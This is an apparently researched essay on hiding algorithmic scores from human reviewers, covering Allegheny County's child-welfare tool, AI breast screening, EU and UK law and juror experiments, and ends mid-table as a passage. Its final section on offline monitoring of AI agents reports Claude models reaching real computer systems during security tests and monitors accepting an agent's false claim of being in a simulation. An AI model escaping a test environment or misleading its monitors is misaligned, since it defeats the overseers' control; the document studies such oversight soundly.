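Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) argues that, because investigators were blind to the score, the rise in cases they opened reflects a real change in which families screeners sent them. If investigators had known the scores, they might have opened more cases either because screeners were sending them families in greater need or because a high score made the same families look worse.

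However, the blind rules out only one alternative explanation. At the same time, the county also gave screeners a larger part in the decision and stopped requiring a home visit before staff could dismiss a report about a child aged four to six. New reports became slightly more common among children of that age whose reports staff dismissed. Investigators' standards may also have shifted between the two periods.

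The second evaluation shows why this matters. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared the same earlier period with about 20,000 children reported after October 2019, when the county was using a later version of the model. The share of reports screened in rose by about 2 percentage points, but the share of those that led to services fell by 8 points. It also fell for abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of the score. So something other than the tool seems to have made investigators less likely to open cases, and the pandemic began during the study. Allegheny County DHS now describes the evidence on case openings as inconclusive.

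The tool may have reduced the number of children taken from their homes. Removals within 180 days of a screened-in report fell by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points after abuse reports. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the tool and the policies introduced with it account for the 1.2-point difference.

Screeners see the score but have not simply copied it. For more than two years, a software fault sometimes displayed wrong scores, and a study summarised in the county's review found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Screeners also had the caller's account and the family's records. The same review cites interviews in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool and did not know what data it used.

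### Racial disparities and families' access to scores

The tool's effect on racial disparities is disputed. The Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that Carnegie Mellon University researchers found the tool flagged 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for "mandatory" investigation in its first two years. Screeners reduced this disparity by overriding the tool, and the share of Black families they sent for investigation did not change after the county adopted the tool.

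Rittenhouse and colleagues used referral records from 2010 to 2019 to compare how decisions about Black and white children changed when staff began using the tool. Before then, staff screened in reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%, and by 48% among reports with the same score. After using abuse reports to adjust for wider trends, the researchers found that the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, also about 48%, though this estimate is imprecise. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. According to the Associated Press, an earlier unpublished analysis by its developers found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations.

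Both sets of findings can be right. A tool can give Black children higher scores on average and still narrow the gap, if staff without it were more inclined to investigate Black families than the scores would justify. Because investigators did not see the scores, any effect of the tool on removals must have come mainly from changes in which families screeners sent to them. Blinding kept investigators from reacting to a biased score, but it could not remove any bias of their own, since they still met the family.

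Parents and their lawyers cannot see the scores either. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that families should have the right to everything in their file. Frank said that when a judge demanded a family's score, the county resisted because it did not want the number to influence the case. Erin Dalton, the department's director, feared that parents who knew their scores might avoid seeking services. Larimer County in Colorado was testing a similar tool and planned to share scores with families. One of its managers called withholding them unethical.

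The county's reason for blinding investigators does not fully justify keeping the score from parents, who are not reviewing the case. But parents who have the score can pass it to the investigator or bring it up in court. The county could give the family the score after the investigator records a finding. The finding would remain independent of the score, and the family could still ask whether a mistake in the data had led to the investigation. A judge might then learn the score from the parents, so the county would have to accept that risk or ask the court to rule on the facts first.

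### How findings come to echo the score

Blinding investigators benefits more than the individual family, because the county can use their findings to judge and improve the model. Developers call the recorded outcome of a case its label. Label contamination occurs when the model's output influences the labels, as it could if DWP's officials saw the flags. The model then appears more accurate than it is, and a new model trained on those labels learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

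Suppose that 40% of high-scoring families and 20% of low-scoring ones need services, and that investigators always discover the truth when they work blind. The records will correctly show that high-scoring families are twice as likely to need help. Now suppose investigators see the scores and, in a random share w of cases, simply go along with them:

share of high-scoring families with a problem on record = w + (1 − w) × 0.40

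share of low-scoring families with a problem on record = (1 − w) × 0.20

If w is 20%, the agency will record problems in 52% of high-scoring families and 16% of low-scoring ones. The ratio rises from 2 to 3.25, although the model has not improved. Four in every 100 low-scoring families need services but do not receive them, and the agency no longer counts them among the model's misses.

The damage from retraining is harder to see. Imagine that families who use publicly funded mental-health care need child-protection services exactly as often as other families, 30% of the time, but that the old model wrongly treats such care as a warning sign. It gives high scores to 60% of these families and 20% of the rest. Investigators again follow the score in 20% of cases:

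families using public care: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 36% with a problem on record

other families: 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 28%

A new model trained on these records will learn a false 8-point difference. If investigators had not seen the scores, both figures would be 30%, and retraining would correct the mistake. The false difference is smaller than the one in the old model's scores, so it might fade over several rounds of retraining. But if the agency acts only on scores above a threshold, a small difference in scores can again produce a large difference in who scores above it.

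Allegheny County tried to avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that its own staff did not control. The first version of the tool predicted whether a judge would place the child in care and whether someone in the community would report the child again. Allegheny County DHS calls placement "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. The judge does rule independently but hears evidence that investigators gathered, so hiding the score from investigators protects this label too. The county later dropped the prediction of new reports because a family can be reported again without serious abuse or neglect.

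Hospital records are a better check because they do not depend on what an investigator believed. The tool's developers found that 0.65% of children with the highest placement score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. Such events are too rare for researchers to measure the model precisely, and they reveal little about neglect.

Blinding investigators also doesn't provide findings on families they never visit. Screeners see the score, so it affects which families are investigated. DWP learns about low-risk cases by sending its officials a random sample of low-risk payment requests, but a child-welfare agency would find it hard to justify investigating families at random. Allegheny County has a partial substitute, because supervisors send many low-scoring reports for investigation. These families are not typical of low-scoring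 families, though, since something in the report worried the staff.

### Two places for AI in breast screening

Two breast-screening studies published in March 2026 brought in the AI at different points in the chain of readers.

The first is GEMINI, which de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. It followed 10,889 women who attended screening in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two people read each woman's mammograms and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. The AI analysed the same images. If it recommended recalling a woman the readers had cleared, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions outlined in yellow.

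The extra panels reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers. Ordinary reading had found 106, so detection rose by 10.4%. Recalls rose by 11.3%, and readings rose by 6%, counting only one reader per extra review. The panels recalled 4.1% of the women they reviewed, close to the 4.6% of AI-only flags that panels recalled in the Stockholm trial. They decided nearly two-thirds of cases within 30 seconds. Their most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram, which the AI had not considered.

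The researchers also used the stored AI opinions to simulate a programme that needed fewer readers. The AI replaced the second reader when it and the first reader both cleared a woman. Combined with the extra panels, this would have kept the same gain in cancers detected, lowered recalls by 0.8% and cut readings by up to 31%. With the panel sizes used in the study, readings would have fallen by 25% for panels of two people and 19% for panels of three.

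The other study, Warren, Venton and colleagues' *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), analysed past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. The researchers kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of an AI made by Google. Pairs of readers arbitrated 8,732 cases across the versions with a human and an AI second reader, following each centre's rules for which cases needed arbitration. They examined the images first, then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marked regions together.

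| | Who saw the AI's opinion | Cancers found | Women recalled | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, extra panels | Panels reviewing AI-only flags | 10.4% more | 11.3% more | 6% more readings |
| GEMINI, panels plus simulated second reader | Panels reviewing AI-only flags | 10.4% more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% fewer readings |
| AI as second reader | Arbiters, alongside the first reader's opinion | 7.8 per 1,000, against 7.6 with two human readers | 3.9%, against 4.2% | About 40% less reading time |

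The London study's differences in cancers and recalls were small enough to be due to chance. Its estimate of reading time assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Replacing the second reader halved the ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall.

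Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage in finding cancers early. The researchers knew which women developed cancer within 39 months. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared between screens or at the next one. After arbitration, about 8% to 9% of these cancers were still flagged, compared with 5% to 6% with two human readers. Arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, and 80 of those cancers were found only later.

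When arbiters overruled the AI on women who had cancer, the AI had often been right by luck. Experts had marked where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. The AI had missed the location in 36 of them, and only 24 had the cancer marked correctly and no other regions marked to distract the arbiters. Most of the arbiters' disagreement with the AI was justified, since they also overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 AI recalls of healthy women that they reviewed.

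Neither study measured the effect of blinding, because neither compared people who saw the AI's opinion with people who did the same job without it. GEMINI shows what the AI could add to decisions that people had already made without it, but some of the 11 extra cancers may have been found because senior readers took another look and were told to recall women for subtle signs. The researchers could have tested this by showing some panels the same scans without the yellow outlines.

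The London study measured a whole process in which arbiters knew which opinion came from the AI. Warren and colleagues say they could not hide this because the AI's marks appeared on the images and the human reader's on paper. Copying both sets of marks onto the same kind of diagram would have allowed a blind comparison, but it would have been less like how a clinic would use the system. The difference in cancers found does not show that GEMINI's arrangement is better, because the two studies also used different AI products and GEMINI does not yet have follow-up data on cancers that appear between screens.

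### Where to place the blind

An organisation can decide who sees the score by asking what each person contributes. People who decide where to direct effort should see it, but those who establish the facts should not see it until they have recorded their findings. Whoever settles disagreements can see both opinions once each is on record. People who grade the model need every score, but should compare the scores with findings made without them.

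The case for showing the score is strongest for people who allocate effort. They choose which cases deserve a closer look, and the score helps them do this. In a randomised trial in Larimer County that Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise, giving child-protection staff access to a risk score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. If staff choose to investigate a case that didn't need it, the investigation can also correct that mistake. Wrongly dismissing a report is harder to correct, so the agency should check a sample of dismissed reports where it can do so without intruding on families.

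Someone who establishes facts may need information that the model used, even if they don't need the score. For example, an investigator about to visit a home should know whether anyone there has a record of violence. The agency can pass on that record without the score. The investigator can check the record, whereas a score of 19 would only give them a reason for suspicion.

Whether the person settling a disagreement should see the AI's score depends on whether they can check the AI's reasons. GEMINI's panels could look at the outlined region and compare it with an earlier scan. If the model produces only a number, a second person who judges the case without seeing either opinion is a safer tiebreaker, provided the model is accurate enough for its output to count as a vote. An official hearing a benefits appeal should likewise decide whether the claim is honest before looking at the score,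 and look at it afterwards only if the claimant disputes how the agency selected the claim.

The person who oversees the system should not also decide the cases used to grade the model. In a small office where one person must do both, the software can hide each score until that person has locked a finding. The overseer should also look for outcomes recorded outside the organisation, such as hospital visits or cancers that appear after an all-clear, because even reviewers who haven't seen the score can make the same mistakes as the model.

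## Legal duties, liability and honesty toward reviewers

An agency that hides scores from its officials may have to show a court that a human controlled its decisions. Laws on automated decisions are usually written on the assumption that this person sees the machine's output and is free to reject it. A blinded official cannot reject a score they have not seen, although the model probably influences their decisions less than those of a colleague who sees every score. The law permits blinded review, but the agency will usually need someone else who sees the output and can act on it.

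### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties of human oversight on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help public authorities decide on benefits. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

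- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- interrupt or stop it

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the necessary technical standards were late. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission may also limit the oversight requirements for some of those products if their own laws protect people equally well.

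The five abilities matter only for the people the organisation assigns to oversight. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but otherwise leaves them free to organise their staff. An agency can therefore assign oversight to someone other than the official who decides each claim. The table covers three designs, and the first has no informed overseer.

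| Ability | Full blinding alone | Delayed reveal | Blinded reviewer, informed overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand limits, notice malfunctions | Training can cover the limits, but malfunctions stay hidden | Yes, after the first decision | Yes, through the overseer |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Possible, though there is no score to over-rely on | Yes, and needed at the second step | Needed by the overseer |
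| Interpret the output | No | Yes, if the screen explains it | Yes, through the overseer |
| Override it in a particular case | Only by accident | Yes | Only if the overseer can step in on single cases |
| Stop the system | No | Only with the authority to do so | Yes, through the overseer |

Full blinding alone fails most of the requirements. Delayed reveal meets them most easily, because the same person forms a view and then considers the model's output. The third design can also comply, but an overseer who only reads monthly totals cannot override the model "in any particular situation". The overseer needs to be able to open a claim and change its outcome before the decision takes effect.

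Checking every disagreement between the model and the official could be a lot of work. In the earlier example, officials who are right 90% of the time would approve 214 of the 300 flagged claims, so the overseer would have to reopen more than two-thirds of the files. The agency could limit these checks to the highest scores. Either way, the overseer would miss the 23 honest claimants whom both the model and the official got wrong, because there is no disagreement to notice. Those claimants depend on the overseer checking a sample of refusals, or on a good appeal process.

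Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent judgment in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. They have to know that the system proposed a match, but neither needs to know what the other concluded. Law-enforcement, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

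### The clause on automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it only requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce it. A provider could try to comply by adding a warning to the manual. Blinding can prevent an official from relying on a score, but it doesn't make the official more aware of the bias.

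On a literal reading, hiding the score does not help an agency comply with this clause. Laux and Ruschemeier favour a broader reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that providers, and ideally deployers too, should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. Blinding could be one such measure if the agency has evidence that it works. Their reading is plausible, but no court has settled the question.

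They also argue that the Act puts the duty in the wrong place. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and staffing, which also affect how far people rely on a machine. Blinding requires the provider to build a screen that can withhold the score and the agency to keep officials from finding it elsewhere. Because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, an agency should check that those instructions allow a blinded mode. If the instructions require reviewers to consult the score before deciding, hiding it could put the agency in breach.

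A provider worried about liability might encourage reviewers to distrust its system, because the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that reviewers would then reject correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people under review. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on all relevant biases, including algorithm aversion.

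Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision seldom proves automation bias. An official who refused an honest claimant may have copied the score or misread a bank statement. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention such as implausibly fast decisions. Delayed reveal would give those experts better evidence, because the log contains the official's judgment before and after seeing the score. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the agency has to make sure its records include the first judgment.

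The same log could help with an exemption in Article 6 of the Act. A system that looks for deviations from past decisions may escape the high-risk category if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and that it is unclear how anyone could prove that a system had no influence. A locked first decision proves that the system did not influence that decision, but it doesn't prove the same for later revisions. The fraud model could not use the exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

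### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose the factors behind it or their weights, and argued that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found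 that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

Having a human make the decision is therefore not enough. An official who refuses 95% of flagged claims after a quick look may be no better a safeguard than the bank employee who refuses nearly everyone with a low score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 even if the agency has met the AI Act's oversight duties and made its staff aware of automation bias.

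Blinding helps with this part of the test. If officials never see the flags and refuse 29% of flagged claims because of what they find in the files, it is hard to argue that they draw strongly on the score. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. An agency that shows scores could measure how much officials rely on them by hiding them on a random set of claims. If officials refuse 29% of flagged claims when blinded and 60% when they see the flags, the scores are having a large effect.

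Blinding the official does not affect the earlier decision to select the claim. In the running example, the software holds the payment as soon as the score passes 0.5, and no human takes part. A delay of a few hours is probably not a significant effect, but a delay of two weeks could make a claimant lose their home. An agency could reduce the legal risk by having a person review long holds, or by paying part of the advance at once.

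Blinding could also make the model's role harder to contest. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The borrower could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would generally lack the information to give one. A blinded official, like the lender, cannot explain why the agency picked a claim. Hiding the score makes the refusal more independent, but the agency must not use the official's ignorance as a reason to tell the claimant nothing.

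### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains that, since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

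Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018, as amended), the parallel rule for law enforcement, includes the same requirement. Under this test, as under the EU one, blinding makes the refusal look more human but leaves the selection to profiling. Ministers may also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

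The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on guidance on automated decision-making from 31 March to 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026). Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the proposed guidance requires human involvement to be active, not tokenistic. The ICO had reason to emphasise this, because it found that many employers called their recruitment tools decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites inconsistent practice.

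The Act does not specify when a reviewer should see the output. In its earlier guidance on AI, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. Taken literally, this requires them to see the recommendation at some point, which favours delayed reveal over full blinding. But the guidance is meant to stop reviewers from rubber-stamping recommendations, which they cannot do if they never see them. An official who reads the whole file, has the authority to approve or refuse, and takes enough time is probably meaningfully involved. A cautious agency could still use delayed reveal for refusals, where a mistake harms the claimant most.

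### Explaining a decision that a blinded official made

Claimants in the EU have two overlapping rights to an explanation. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, they are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

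The AI Act adds a second right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is hard to tell whether a decision made after blinded review is based on that output. An agency could argue that its official refused a claim because of a forged tenancy agreement, not the score. The claimant could reply that nobody would have examined the agreement without the flag. The claimant has the better argument if the right is meant to reveal the AI's role, but the wording of the article does not settle the question.

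It is also unclear when this right takes effect in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the postponement does not mention the article. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define these systems for benefits and other listed uses do not apply until December 2027.

An agency can avoid the dispute by explaining both steps. In a refusal letter, it could state that a model selected the claim for checking, name the main factors behind the selection, and then give the official's own reasons for refusing. Since the official doesn't know about the model's selection, the software or the overseer would add that part after the official has locked the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. To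 do that, a claimant may need to know, for example, about an outdated address that raised the score as well as the document that led to the refusal.

### How jurors judge a missed flag

Doctors also have reason to care what they were shown, because a stored AI flag can be used as evidence against them. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

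| What participants read | Blamed the radiologist, brain bleed | Blamed the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting an AI flag increased blame on the radiologist by 14 to 17 percentage points. Blame fell only slightly when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, and chance could explain the reductions. Radiologists who see a flag therefore have a legal reason to act on it even when they think it is wrong, which could lead them to recall more healthy patients. Hiding the flag until they have recorded a reading would remove that pressure from their first judgment.

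The order of reading may also matter to jurors. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, about three-quarters of participants blamed a radiologist who had read a brain scan once, while seeing the AI's flag. A little over half blamed one who had read it first without AI and then again with the AI's output. Delaying the AI's output may therefore protect a doctor who ends up disagreeing with it, perhaps because two readings look more careful than one.

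AI advice does not always increase liability. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection.

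None of these experiments tested a case in which the AI flagged the bleed but the doctor was not shown the flag. The closest comparison is the radiologist who worked without AI, since neither doctor could have ignored a warning. But jurors in a blinded case would also learn that the hospital had the flag and chose not to tell the doctor, so they might blame the doctor less and the hospital more. A hospital that stored the flag and never compared it with the doctor's reading would have particular trouble defending itself, because it did nothing with information that might have saved the patient.

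The hospital would be in a stronger legal position if it compared every blinded reading with the AI's before releasing the result, and sent disagreements to a second doctor. That doctor would see the flag and could be blamed for dismissing it, so blinding moves some of the legal risk to them. They should record why they dismissed a flag, for example because the shadow looked the same on an earlier scan. The experiments are only a rough guide to real trials, since participants read short accounts online and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors.

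### Discrimination that blinding leaves in place

Blinding removes a biased model's influence on the reviewer, but not the reviewer's own bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied both with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

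One group of professionals decided without AI grades. Another received grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third received grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. Before choosing, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans after allowing for the applicants' other characteristics. The advantage for women disappeared with the fair AI and became an advantage for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce the nationality bias. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

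If an employer used the generic AI, hiding its grades would stop them from influencing the professionals against women but would leave the professionals' preference for German applicants. If it used the fair AI, hiding the grades would remove a correction to the professionals' decisions. An organisation that blinds its reviewers therefore still has to compare their decisions across groups. It might also hide the applicant's gender and nationality, although an official who checks identity documents needs to see them.

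The experiment also casts doubt on warnings as a remedy. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate and that the fair AI was designed to avoid this, but participants were no less likely to follow the generic AI. This is discouraging for a law that relies on awareness, though the warning was about discrimination, not automation bias. Participants followed neither AI closely, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the grades were two points apart. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

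### What to tell the reviewers

An organisation could get the strongest blind by never telling reviewers that it uses a model, but the AI Act makes this difficult. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which the workers will be subject. It is debatable whether an official who checks claims is "subject" to a model that scores claimants. *Recital 92*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers more broadly to informing workers about the planned deployment of high-risk AI in the workplace. The Act also requires organisations to support AI literacy among staff involved in operating and using their AI systems. This duty already applies, although the July 2026 amendments clarified that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

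The duty to inform is clearer if the agency uses the scores to judge its officials. For example, an overseer might notice that one official approves far more high-scoring claims than colleagues do and raise it at the official's annual review. Systems meant for monitoring and evaluating workers are a separate high-risk use under the Act, so using the fraud model this way could give the agency new legal duties. It would also be unfair to judge officials against a score they were not allowed to see, particularly when most flags are wrong.

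There are also ethical reasons for openness. Officials sign their decisions and may have to defend them to a claimant or a tribunal. Officials who believe their queue is a random sample may unknowingly mislead a claimant by saying that nobody suspected anything. Those who would object to the model cannot raise concerns if they don't know it exists. Campaigners or journalists may also reveal the model, as freedom of information requests have done with welfare systems, and officials who learn from a newspaper what their employer concealed may distrust its later assurances.

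Telling officials that some claims in the queue are flagged, without saying which, avoids most of the deception. Patients in a drug trial similarly agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but a patient can decline to join a trial more easily than an official can decline part of a job. Consulting staff and their representatives beforehand partly substitutes for consent.

If the queue contains enough control cases, being open with officials about the model weakens the blinding only slightly. The agency can explain in general terms what the model looks for, why individual flags are hidden, who sees the scores, and whether anyone will compare the scores with officials' decisions. It should also tell officials how to report a suspected fault in the model, since they may notice that many strange cases are arriving even if they can't see why.

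The agency must also avoid false statements about individual claims. In a referral note, "selected for checking" is true of both flagged claims and controls, but "randomly selected" is false of a flagged claim. The duty to avoid false statements also applies to fabricated test cases. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, but screeners know about the practice and see a message when an image was fake. An agency that plants test claims could likewise announce the practice in advance and identify each test once the official has decided it.

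## Applying blinding to the monitoring of AI systems

AI developers now run review queues much like the benefits agency's, except that the cases are records of what their own systems have done. Many of these systems are agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files with little supervision. A second model, called a monitor, reads transcripts of the agents' work and flags suspicious activity, and a person judges what it flags. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this offline monitoring because the review happens after the agent has acted.

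### From an agent's action to a person's decision

Anthropic described one such pipeline in its February 2026 risk report. The monitor checked a sample of what Claude Code, its programming agent, did for employees, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

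By April 2026, when Anthropic published a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week. One monitor now read what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and another also read the requests it had received. Filters discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags before the summarising tool passed the most worrying transcripts to a researcher. If the researcher escalated a case, staff discussed how much effort to put into investigating it. The blog rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still describes two offline monitors, which cover different shares of internal traffic.

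Google DeepMind (2026) has built a prototype that reviews the transcripts of coding agents, categorises each flagged event by threat and escalates findings to people. It has analysed about a million tasks. According to Fortune (2026), most of the flagged events came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to fulfil it, rather than from hostile intent. Google (2026) combines automated systems with human review to detect misuse of its consumer products, and also draws on user feedback, social media and trusted partners.

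In these accounts, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind reports hiding the flag from the people who review flagged cases. Anthropic's researchers start from a model's summary of what may have gone wrong, which is close to the opposite of blinded review.

Some monitoring cannot be blinded. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. That person has to know what triggered the alert. Blinding is better suited to the slower review of transcripts, where a delay of a few minutes does little harm.

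### What a developer could hide

The monitor's score is the easiest thing to hide. The software can use it to select transcripts, then show them in shuffled order without their scores. A reviewer who can read the transcript gains little from knowing its score.

Hiding the verdict hinders the reviewer more, because the verdict indicates what kind of problem to look for. But the verdict can also bias how the reviewer interprets an ambiguous act. If an agent deletes files that its user wanted to keep, a reviewer who has just read "sabotage" may mistake a misunderstanding for malice. Google DeepMind found misunderstandings to be the more common of the two. The developer could ask the reviewer to record what the agent did, whether the user had allowed it and how much harm it caused, and only then show the monitor's verdict.

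The monitor's written reasons are probably the most persuasive part of its output. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic found that one set of monitors would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the agent's repeated claim that it was working in a simulation. A reviewer who relied on a summary from such a monitor would start with the same false account.

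People can also make this mistake when no monitor is involved. In its first report on the incidents, the company said that the agents appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the agents' reasoning had been biased, and that it should not have based such strong claims on their statements. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of individual commands from the incident, without the story that preceded them. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Human reviewers might also benefit from seeing what an agent did before reading how it or the monitor explained it, much as fingerprint examiners study the print from the crime scene before the suspect's. The experiment tested models, though, so its relevance to people is a guess.

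A developer could also hide whether a case came from a monitor, a user report or a random draw. Reviewers may take a colleague's report more seriously than a monitor's flag, just as the screening panels in Stockholm seem to have taken radiologists' flags more seriously than the AI's. Mixing the sources in one queue makes it harder to infer that a monitor flagged a given transcript. However, a user's report may contain facts that the transcript lacks, such as which files went missing. The developer could copy those facts into a standard case note and show the source only to the system overseer.

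The reviewer still needs to know how the transcript arose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a search of past conversations in which a model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. An employee testing a safety filter may type the same words as someone planning an attack, so a reviewer who doesn't know who the user was could badly misjudge the transcript.

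### Pointing to a passage without giving a verdict

Long transcripts make full blinding impractical. The agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, and someone who reviews 50 transcripts a week can't read transcripts that long closely, so reviewers need to know where to look. One compromise is to point them to the relevant passage without revealing the monitor's conclusion about it.

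The best evidence for this approach comes from fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output helped people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict.

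The checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, of which it got only 60.5% right. They showed different parts of the checker's output to different groups of about 72 raters. The table shows how accurate the raters were on these 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
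|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
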